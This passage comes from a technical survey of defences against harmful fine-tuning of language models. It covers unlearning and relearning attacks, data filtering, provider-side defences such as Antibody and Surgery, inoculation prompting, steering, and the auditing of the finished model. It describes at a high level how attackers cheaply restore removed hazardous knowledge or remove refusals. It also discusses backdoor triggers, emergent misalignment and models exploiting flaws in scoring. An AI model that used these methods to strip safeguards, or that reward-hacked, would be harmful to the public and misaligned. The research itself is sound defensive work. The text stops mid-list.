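which multiplies $h$ by a single number. The second layer works out that number and divides by it, so the model's outputs stay the same. The developer collects the hidden states of known harmful examples and chooses a symmetric matrix $W$ for which $hW = 0$ on all of them. Every term in the first layer's gradient contains $hW$, so these examples would send no gradient back to the earlier layers.

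At exactly zero, however, the second layer can't recover $h$. At any other value, the two layers together return their input unchanged, so by the chain rule they also pass the gradient unchanged. The blocking therefore comes, in practice, from an added rule that suppresses the gradient whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is at or below a threshold.

An attacker who could remove this rule would face no defence. The paper assumes that the provider protects the gate from tampering, for example by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computations, and excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain it. A model released this way is only partly open, and its security depends mainly on how well that protection works.

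With the gate in place, harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples didn't raise the attack success rate in any of six tests. On one set of harmful requests, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 1%, while the rate for the undefended model rose to 74%. But in four of the six tests, the developer had built the gate from the same 100 examples that the attacker used. In the other two, the developer had set the threshold high enough to block its own harmful examples, and the gate also blocked 21% and 31% of safe ones. These results show that the gate stops examples it already covers, but they provide little evidence about new ones.

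Adding ordinary examples to preserve capabilities wouldn't destroy this model, because the gate is meant to let safe examples through. But training on them would change the earlier layers, and therefore the hidden states that the gate measures. The paper reports that with a fixed threshold, the gate still blocked harmful examples to some degree after training on safe data. It also reports that large enough updates can breach the gate when a small share of the harmful examples falls outside the protected region.

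## Removing or withholding the knowledge an attacker would restore

A model that refuses a dangerous question may still have the answer stored in its weights, which helps explain why TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. If the model never learned the answer, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

A developer can apply unlearning to a finished model or keep the knowledge out of the training data from the start. Unlearning takes far less compute, but most unlearning methods only hide the knowledge.

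### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the condition is

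$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger test for it with an attack. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on 628 of these facts, and the tester asks it about another 157. Since the facts are unrelated, training on the first group can't teach the model the second, so any knowledge it recovers must still have been in the weights.

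The main tests used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on unwanted text. With every method, the attack brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to at least 88% of the original model's, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. That ratio overstates the recovery somewhat because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for example, 88% of that would be about 53%, which is four fifths of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

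Many evaluations add facts to a model by fine-tuning and then test whether unlearning removes them. Unlearning looked stronger in this setup, so these evaluations may overestimate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pre-training.

### Relearning from loosely related data

A toy model shows how training on some facts can bring back others. Suppose the model's score for the right answer to question $i$ is $k_i - s$, where $k_i$ is stored separately for each fact and $s$ is a suppression term that all the facts share. Unlearning can lower every score by raising $s$ from 0 to 5, without changing any $k_i$. An attacker who trains the model on a few of the facts pushes $s$ back towards 0, which raises the scores for the other facts too.

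In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and fine-tuned it on excerpts that never contained the words "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then name Hermione Granger again when asked a question about her. The attack worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Fine-tuning on general text based on public articles also restored answers about hazardous biology that the text didn't contain.

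Training on data about other subjects may also restore the removed knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared when they gave each dataset the same number of training steps and took the best result along the way. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that a shared topic matters most, but its on-topic datasets were larger and so gave the model more training steps. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

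They then compared topic and sentence form directly, using invented authors. The model had to forget certain authors' full names. Fine-tuning on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in...?" about different authors restored more of these names than fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors. This held for all three unlearning methods they tried. In terms of the toy model, the suppression seems to depend partly on the form of the question. Yoon and colleagues reduced relearning by paraphrasing the questions into many different forms before unlearning them.

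### Representation noising

Two years before SpecDef, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy the internal information that relearning exploits. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is a retain loss, here the next-token loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign. The noise term measures how far the model's hidden states on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. RepNoise estimates this distance at each layer by comparing a sample of hidden states with a sample of noise.

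The noise term addresses a weakness of the ascent term. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the hidden states and $Y$ the output. Since the output depends on the input only through the hidden states,

$$I(X; Y) \le I(X; Z)$$

Raising the loss on harmful answers can make the left side small while the right side stays large. The early layers then still process harmful requests as before, and an attacker only has to repair the last few layers. If the hidden states are noise that doesn't depend on the input, they carry no information about it for the later layers to use.

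Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with harmful questions and answers and had a classifier score its replies from 0 to 1, where higher is more harmful:

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
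| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Without its noise term, RepNoise gave no protection against the stronger attacks. The full method lowered the model's MMLU score only from 46% to 45%, and the model could learn five harmless writing tasks as well as before.

They froze some layers while applying the defence to test whether it has to reach deep into the network. With the first ten or so layers frozen, the score after the weakest attack was 0.73, worse than with no defence. With the middle layers frozen, the defence withstood the weakest attack (0.13) but not an attack with ten times as much data (0.55). Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. Freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 on the larger dataset, which is inconsistent with the 0.13 from freezing the whole top third. The early layers clearly matter, but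 the finer comparisons may be noisy.

RepNoise also has narrow coverage. It resisted fine-tuning on categories of harm left out of its training data, as long as they came from the same dataset, but fine-tuning on a different set of harmful questions could break it. Rosati and colleagues report that an attacker who searches thoroughly over training settings can also succeed.

### Distilling into a fresh network

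A model can behave perfectly after unlearning and still retain the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

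Distillation trains one network (the student) to copy another's (the teacher's) outputs. The student sees only those outputs, so knowledge that never appears in them has no obvious way to reach it. A developer doesn't have an oracle, meaning a model that never learned the unwanted knowledge, but can use an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead. Lee and colleagues used three standard methods to make models unlearn Korean, then distilled each one into a randomly initialized network. All three students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the teacher. In a similar test that removed multiplication and division, the unlearning method RMU left a model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its student was less robust than the others.

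Training a student from scratch is expensive, so their method UNDO resets the network only partly. It starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that sets a new network's initial weights. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network survives, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 combine to 0.212, so the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep.

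A larger $\alpha$ makes the student more robust but makes the repair take longer. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Removing multiplication and division required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. This compute is in addition to what was used to train the original model. UNDO is therefore most attractive to developers who already planned to distil a large model into a cheaper one, or who can't label their whole training set.

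The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.9 percentage points, and some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as its pre-training used.

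### Filtering the pre-training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the most direct approach on a larger scale. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of technical terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two listed terms pass. In pre-training, about 92% did.
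2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the first 500 billion tokens they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text, they filtered one model's data with the word list alone and another's with both the word list and the classifier.

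Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Models trained on the filtered data scored at chance on this second test, and the researchers found no loss of general ability outside biology.

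The attacker fine-tuned each model on the papers the word list was drawn from, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated every weight and two used LoRA. Averaged over the four runs, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one, and they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on harmful text.

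Resisting 10,000 steps is only a modest obstacle to an attacker, since each attack took at most about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when given the passage, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned before taking the same test. An attacker with a search tool could exploit this gap, although someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

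A filter can also remove individual tokens from a document and keep the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

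### Protein models

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less encouraging result. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), concerns models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. Researchers use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several open biological models have left viral data out of training as a safeguard.

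Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on about 315 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Removing viral proteins worked at first, lowering the 3-billion-weight model's correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changing it for others. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, filtered ones improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations.

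The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences for up to 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Average performance returned to the unfiltered level at every size. The study's assumptions, which include $4 for an hour on an H100 processor, put the cost at roughly:

| Model size | Predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins | Predicting the effects of viral mutations |
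| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Recovery takes more training in larger models because filtering leaves them a wider gap to close, which outweighs their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become an obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend is uncertain. Recovery also made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than its gain on viral proteins.

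Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on permitted data (measurements from non-viral proteins) closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations, but an unfiltered model given the same training still performed better.

### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens and took about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. The largest protein model tested by Maiwald and colleagues needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs and at least twice as many tokens to recover fully. If they had stopped after 305 million tokens, they too might have reported that their largest model resisted the attack. They estimate that one *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50 and describe the safeguard as reversible for less than $100.

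The attackers' data also differed. The protein attacker could train on the same viral sequences the developer had removed, because they are in public databases. The *Deep Ignorance* attacker had 24,453 papers to replace what the filter had removed from a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents. An attacker with a larger and better collection might have done more damage.

How well withholding works may also depend on the kind of knowledge. A fact about a laboratory technique is hard to guess from unrelated text, but viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all other proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some biological models, and that simple classifiers can find useful signals about viruses already present in the models' hidden states. Maiwald and colleagues' evidence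 is mixed. Non-viral training restored part of the lost ability, but removing particular viral families mostly affected those families. They conclude that controlling access to the data could help where filtering alone doesn't.

### Safeguards that concern behaviour

Filtering suits knowledge that depends on a small set of documents. But refusal and honesty don't depend on a model lacking particular facts. A model needs the same knowledge to lie about a subject as to tell the truth, so a developer can't withhold one ability and keep the other. Insults and threats need hardly any specialised knowledge, and an attacker can teach a model to produce them with a few examples.

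O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. Earlier work had found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful content to reject it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these findings apply to tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, and not to precise scientific knowledge, but they haven't tested the distinction directly.

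Removing knowledge doesn't have to interfere with refusal training. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. An attacker could presumably still train those refusals away, but the model would still have little medical knowledge.

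## Protecting fine-tuning that the provider runs

A provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data keeps control of the loss, the optimiser and the release of the result, unlike a developer who publishes the weights. But it doesn't control or know the intention behind the data. A collection of programs with security holes could come from a company building a tool to detect such holes, from a saboteur, or from someone who never noticed them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, assume that the provider can't separate harmful examples from benign ones. Many defences therefore train on the whole dataset and limit the effect of the harmful examples. They often rely on the provider's own collection of harmful requests, some paired with refusals and some with harmful answers.

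### Staying close to the original model

SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa, from Huang and colleagues, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and adds a penalty that grows as the weights drift. Customers can't remove the penalty because the provider runs the fine-tuning, whereas an attacker with open weights could leave it out. The penalty applies to every customer, so it also limits legitimate learning.

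*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest maths problems. Lisa reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.9%, and accuracy on the maths task fell from 10.9% to 9.2%. With Gemma-2-9B, harmful answers fell from 32.1% to 13.0%. But Liu and colleagues found that a Gemma-2-9B model gave more harmful answers with Lisa (32.2%) than with no defence (27.3%). They updated every weight of a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, whereas Nguyen, Le and colleagues did their own safety training and used LoRA. Li and colleagues found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and its earlier safety training.

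ConstrainedSFT limits how far the model's predictions for the first tokens of an answer can move from the original model's. This makes sense if safety training mostly affects those tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B with 10% harmful data, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 27.6% to 17.6% when the customer's task was maths. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, the share fell only from 31.0% to 29.2%, and accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 84.1%. A topic name is only a token or two long, so the constraint may have covered the entire answer.

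### Antibody

During fine-tuning, Antibody reduces the weight of examples that the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. Before the customer's data arrive, it uses safety training to flatten the harmful loss near the released weights, much as Booster does, but it adjusts the strength of the penalty at every step. It also trains the model to keep refusing after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

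During fine-tuning, the program compares the customer's answer $y_i$ to each request $x_i$ with a generic refusal $y_r$, and turns the comparison into a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)} \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

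where $\ell_i$ is the average loss per token on example $i$. Suppose a batch has three benign examples with scores of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2, and $\tau$ is 1. Ordinary training would give each a weight of 25%. Antibody gives each benign example 33.1% and the harmful one 0.6%. As the model learns the benign task, the benign scores rise and the gap widens.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on four kinds of customer data, each with 20% harmful examples. The share of harmful answers afterwards was:

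| Customer's task | No defence | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying film reviews | 36.3% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Classifying news stories | 34.6% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 1.2% |
| Grade-school maths | 23.9% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 11.4% | 36.9% | 24.2% |

Average performance on the customers' tasks was 63.5% with Antibody, 62.6% with no defence and 65.2% with Booster. On the maths data, flattening alone reduced harmful answers to 13.0%, adding the weights brought them to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training brought them to 1.2%.

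The result on general instructions is much weaker. It comes from a single run with five times as many passes over the data. The longer training may explain the difference, or harmful requests may stand out less among varied instructions than among maths problems.

Because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, a batch made up entirely of harmful examples has as much influence as it would in ordinary training. The tests used at most 25% harmful data. The provider's harmful examples also came from the same collection as the customer's, though no examples were shared. PATCHER protected much less well against data from an unfamiliar source, and Antibody might too.

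### Surgery

Surgery uses a pattern in the model's attention heads, which set how strongly each token draws on others. Many heads put a large share of their attention on a single token, often the first, even when it has little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

Let $\alpha_h$ be the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink in head $h$. The provider measures it on harmful requests with harmful answers, and again on harmful requests with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

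$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

Surgery penalises positive divergences while it trains on the customer's data. If $f$ is the loss on that data and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\Big[\nabla f(\theta_t) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \nabla \max(0, d_h)\Big]$$

A head that gives the sink 0.70 of its attention on harmful answers and 0.60 on refusals has a divergence of 0.10, so training reduces the divergence. Training does not penalize a head with the two values swapped.

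When 10% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuning data was harmful, Surgery reduced harmful answers from 27.6% to 8.9% and raised accuracy on the maths task from 64.7% to 68.5%. Raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 20% increased harmful answers only from 8.8% to 9.3%. Surgery added about three minutes to an 11-minute training run and 5 GB to its memory use, whereas Lisa added 51 GB.

It is less clear why this works. Liu and colleagues propose that heads with positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. But when they fine-tuned a model with Lisa and raised the harmful share of the data from 0 to 50%, the number of such heads rose only from 553 to 580. They also switched off heads in each group, but the paper is inconsistent about which group's removal made the model safer.

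Surgery's performance also depends on the learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, 23.3% of answers were harmful and accuracy on the maths task fell to 6.2%. At a tenth of the usual rate, 1.5% of answers were harmful, but accuracy was only 19.4%. This would be a serious flaw in an open-weight defence, but a provider can fix the learning rate at a value that works, though the best value may differ between customers.

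### Inoculation prompting

Another approach leaves the bad examples in the data at full weight and changes what the model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when training ends.

A simple model shows how asking for a trait during training can prevent a language model from learning it. Suppose the training answers show a trait at level 3, the weights contribute $\theta$ and the prompt contributes $c$. Training adjusts the weights until $\theta + c = 3$, so $\theta$ ends at 3 without a prompt but at 1 with a prompt that contributes 2. When that prompt is removed, the trait drops to level 1. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a similar theory, in which the final level of the trait under the training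 prompt depends on what training rewards and not on the prompt.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said the model always speaks Spanish, the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals, the model answered in Spanish without them.

They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Models trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. But a similar prompt that mentioned writing code and not errors gave no protection.

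Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor when the prompt doesn't identify the trigger. In a dataset with 6,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, the prompt only had to mention that the model misbehaves when an unusual token appears. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the provider still has to suspect a backdoor.

The largest reported use is in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the resulting emergent misalignment.

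The main failure is that other prompts can often still elicit the trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against emergent misalignment from five datasets of bad advice. On average, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned without a system prompt, compared with 48.1% when the inoculation prompt was used again.

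In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. Inoculation stopped this almost completely in most training runs, but the model made the claim nearly 100% of the time when given the inoculation prompt again. In some runs, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt, or even asked for the opposite, also brought the behaviour back.

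Training on the model's own answers can help. In another test, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned after it was trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after it was trained on another model's. Benign and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment.

A provider can't rely on inoculation to stop a malicious customer who can write their own system prompts, because that customer can search for a prompt that restores the trait. Inoculation is better suited to preventing traits that nobody wanted. The provider also has to know which trait to name, and the method works poorly if the original model won't show that trait when asked.

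### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait through the model's activations instead of a prompt. The provider finds a direction $v$ in the activations that corresponds to the trait, by comparing the model's activations under prompts that encourage and discourage it. During fine-tuning, the program changes each hidden state $h$ at the chosen layers to

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

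and it stops adding the vector when training ends. The coefficient $c$ plays the same role as the prompt's contribution in the simple model above.

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. This also made the model more likely to make things up. Preventative steering returned fabrication to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 79%, compared with 93% without steering. Ordinary steering, which subtracts the vector when the finished model answers, cut accuracy to 37% for the same reduction in fabrication.

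An independent audit found much weaker suppression. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data designed to produce sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (made-up content). After ordinary fine-tuning, the models showed the trait 89–100% of the time. With the strongest steering tested, they still showed sycophancy 28–76% of the time and hallucination 70–95% of the time. The gap could be because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, or because the audit's training data showed the traits much more directly.

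Steering also changed the models' refusals. Training on the hallucination data had badly damaged them, and steering reduced the attack success rate on one test from 61–91% to 4–22%. The results with the sycophancy data were mixed. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model improved on one safety test but complied with 59% of unsafe requests on another, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single run. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a provider that checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

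*Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation* (Samyani et al., 2026) reports that steering suppressed traits as well as or better than inoculation prompting, and that prompts could usually trigger less of the trait afterward. As a commenter pointed out, the evidence on emergent misalignment is thin. The undefended models were misaligned only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time on an eight-question test, which makes the methods hard to compare.

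Riché and colleagues replace the prompt or vector with a LoRA adapter trained on the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter and keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the customer's task, then discard it. In three tests where a prompt couldn't reliably produce the trait, the adapters worked in all three and preventative steering worked in two. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. The simplest version of the adapter method created no new triggers in the three setups where they looked for them, but the model learned less of the wanted behaviour than with inoculation prompting. Across nine setups, the differences between the adapters and the best alternatives were too uncertain to say how much the adapters help.

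### Repair after fine-tuning

The provider can also let ordinary fine-tuning finish and then repair the model. Antidote, by Huang and colleagues, identifies weights associated with harmful behaviour and prunes them (sets them to zero). It is unrelated to AntiDote, the hypernetwork method. Safe LoRA projects the customer's adapter onto directions that the provider considers safe, and SOMF merges the fine-tuned model with the original.

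Repair doesn't have to keep the model safe throughout training, which is an advantage because an unusual learning rate or a long run can defeat defences that do. But it may undo some of what the model learned for the customer's task, because removing harmful behaviour damages task performance if both rely on the same weights or directions.

Further training on good examples is another form of repair. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. Misalignment fell to nearly zero on standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code format, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The repair largely worked, but testing only with standard questions would have overstated its success.

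### Testing the finished model and checking the account

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) found that checking each training example separately is fundamentally limited, because data that look harmless can still teach harmful behaviour. Testing the finished model avoids this problem in principle, since it measures the combined effect of all the examples. The provider can compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning and withhold the fine-tuned model if it is less safe.

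Standard test questions can miss misalignment that other prompts reveal. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. With the code-format prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A provider that adds safety data to a customer's upload could produce the same pattern and wrongly conclude from standard tests that the mixture had worked.

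The provider has the customer's data, so it can build tests that reuse the data's topics, formats and system prompts. If it has used inoculation, it can also look for prompts that produce hidden states in the model similar to those produced by the inoculated training data. Kwon and colleagues found that in a 7-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought back misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. In a 14-billion-weight model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

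Automated auditors can search more widely. Riché and colleagues had an auditor hold 20 conversations with each of their models, collected the 50 most damaging prompts from each, and tried the combined set on every model. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but finding no failures is only weak evidence of safety.

Rare failures also take many answers to detect. At a misalignment rate of 0.41%, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and all 730 prompts must contain the right cue. Repeating this for many possible cues and every customer's model would be expensive. A provider could reserve the longest tests for unusual datasets or for customers it knows little about.

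Checks on a customer's account can provide evidence of intent that the data and the model do not. For example, insecure code is less suspicious from a verified security company than from a new account with no history. The provider can also examine all of a customer's uploads together, in case someone has split a harmful dataset across several jobs. Because the provider hosts the finished model, it can monitor the customer's requests, screen the answers and withdraw access. None of the studies above measured how well such checks work. The checks would be weaker against attackers who can easily open new accounts, and stricter identity checks would burden legitimate customers.

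## Measuring resistance to fine-tuning

Researchers who invent a defence usually test it first, and other groups often find it weaker than those first tests suggested. This can happen even when the inventors are careful. A model's resistance is its safety score $S$ after the worst attack in a set $\mathcal{A}$, but nobody can run every attack in the set. A test covers a smaller selection $\mathcal{A}'$, and

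$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}'} S\big(A(\theta_0)\big) \;\ge\; \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} S\big(A(\theta_0)\big)$$

Measurement errors aside, a test can therefore overstate resistance but never understate it, and adding attacks can only lower the result.

People who develop a defence tend to test it against a narrow range of attacks. Many fix the learning rate and the number of steps, which an attacker can vary. Some run each attack only once. If an attack breaks a defence in one run out of five, depending on the order of the training examples, a single run has an 80% chance of missing this, and five runs still have a 33% chance. The harmful examples also often come from the same dataset that the developers used to build the defence. PATCHER, which trains a model against long simulated attacks, did much worse when the attacker's data came from a different dataset.

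Some metrics can also mislead, because a model that produces only nonsense may look safe. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) scores accuracy, compliance and text quality separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is refusing or can no longer write coherently.

### Repeating the original tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, and RepNoise turns a model's hidden states on harmful text into noise. They chose these defences because both teams had clearly stated which attacks their defence covered and what would count as failure. They attacked the models the two teams had released, mostly with the kinds of attack each team claimed to resist.

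The RepNoise team reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated this test with the same model, code, settings, data and harmfulness classifier. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order and chose the most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, they found that changing the random seed could be enough to make either defence fail.

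Three other small changes also altered the results:

- They ran the same attack, with the same settings, on a different implementation of the fine-tuning program.
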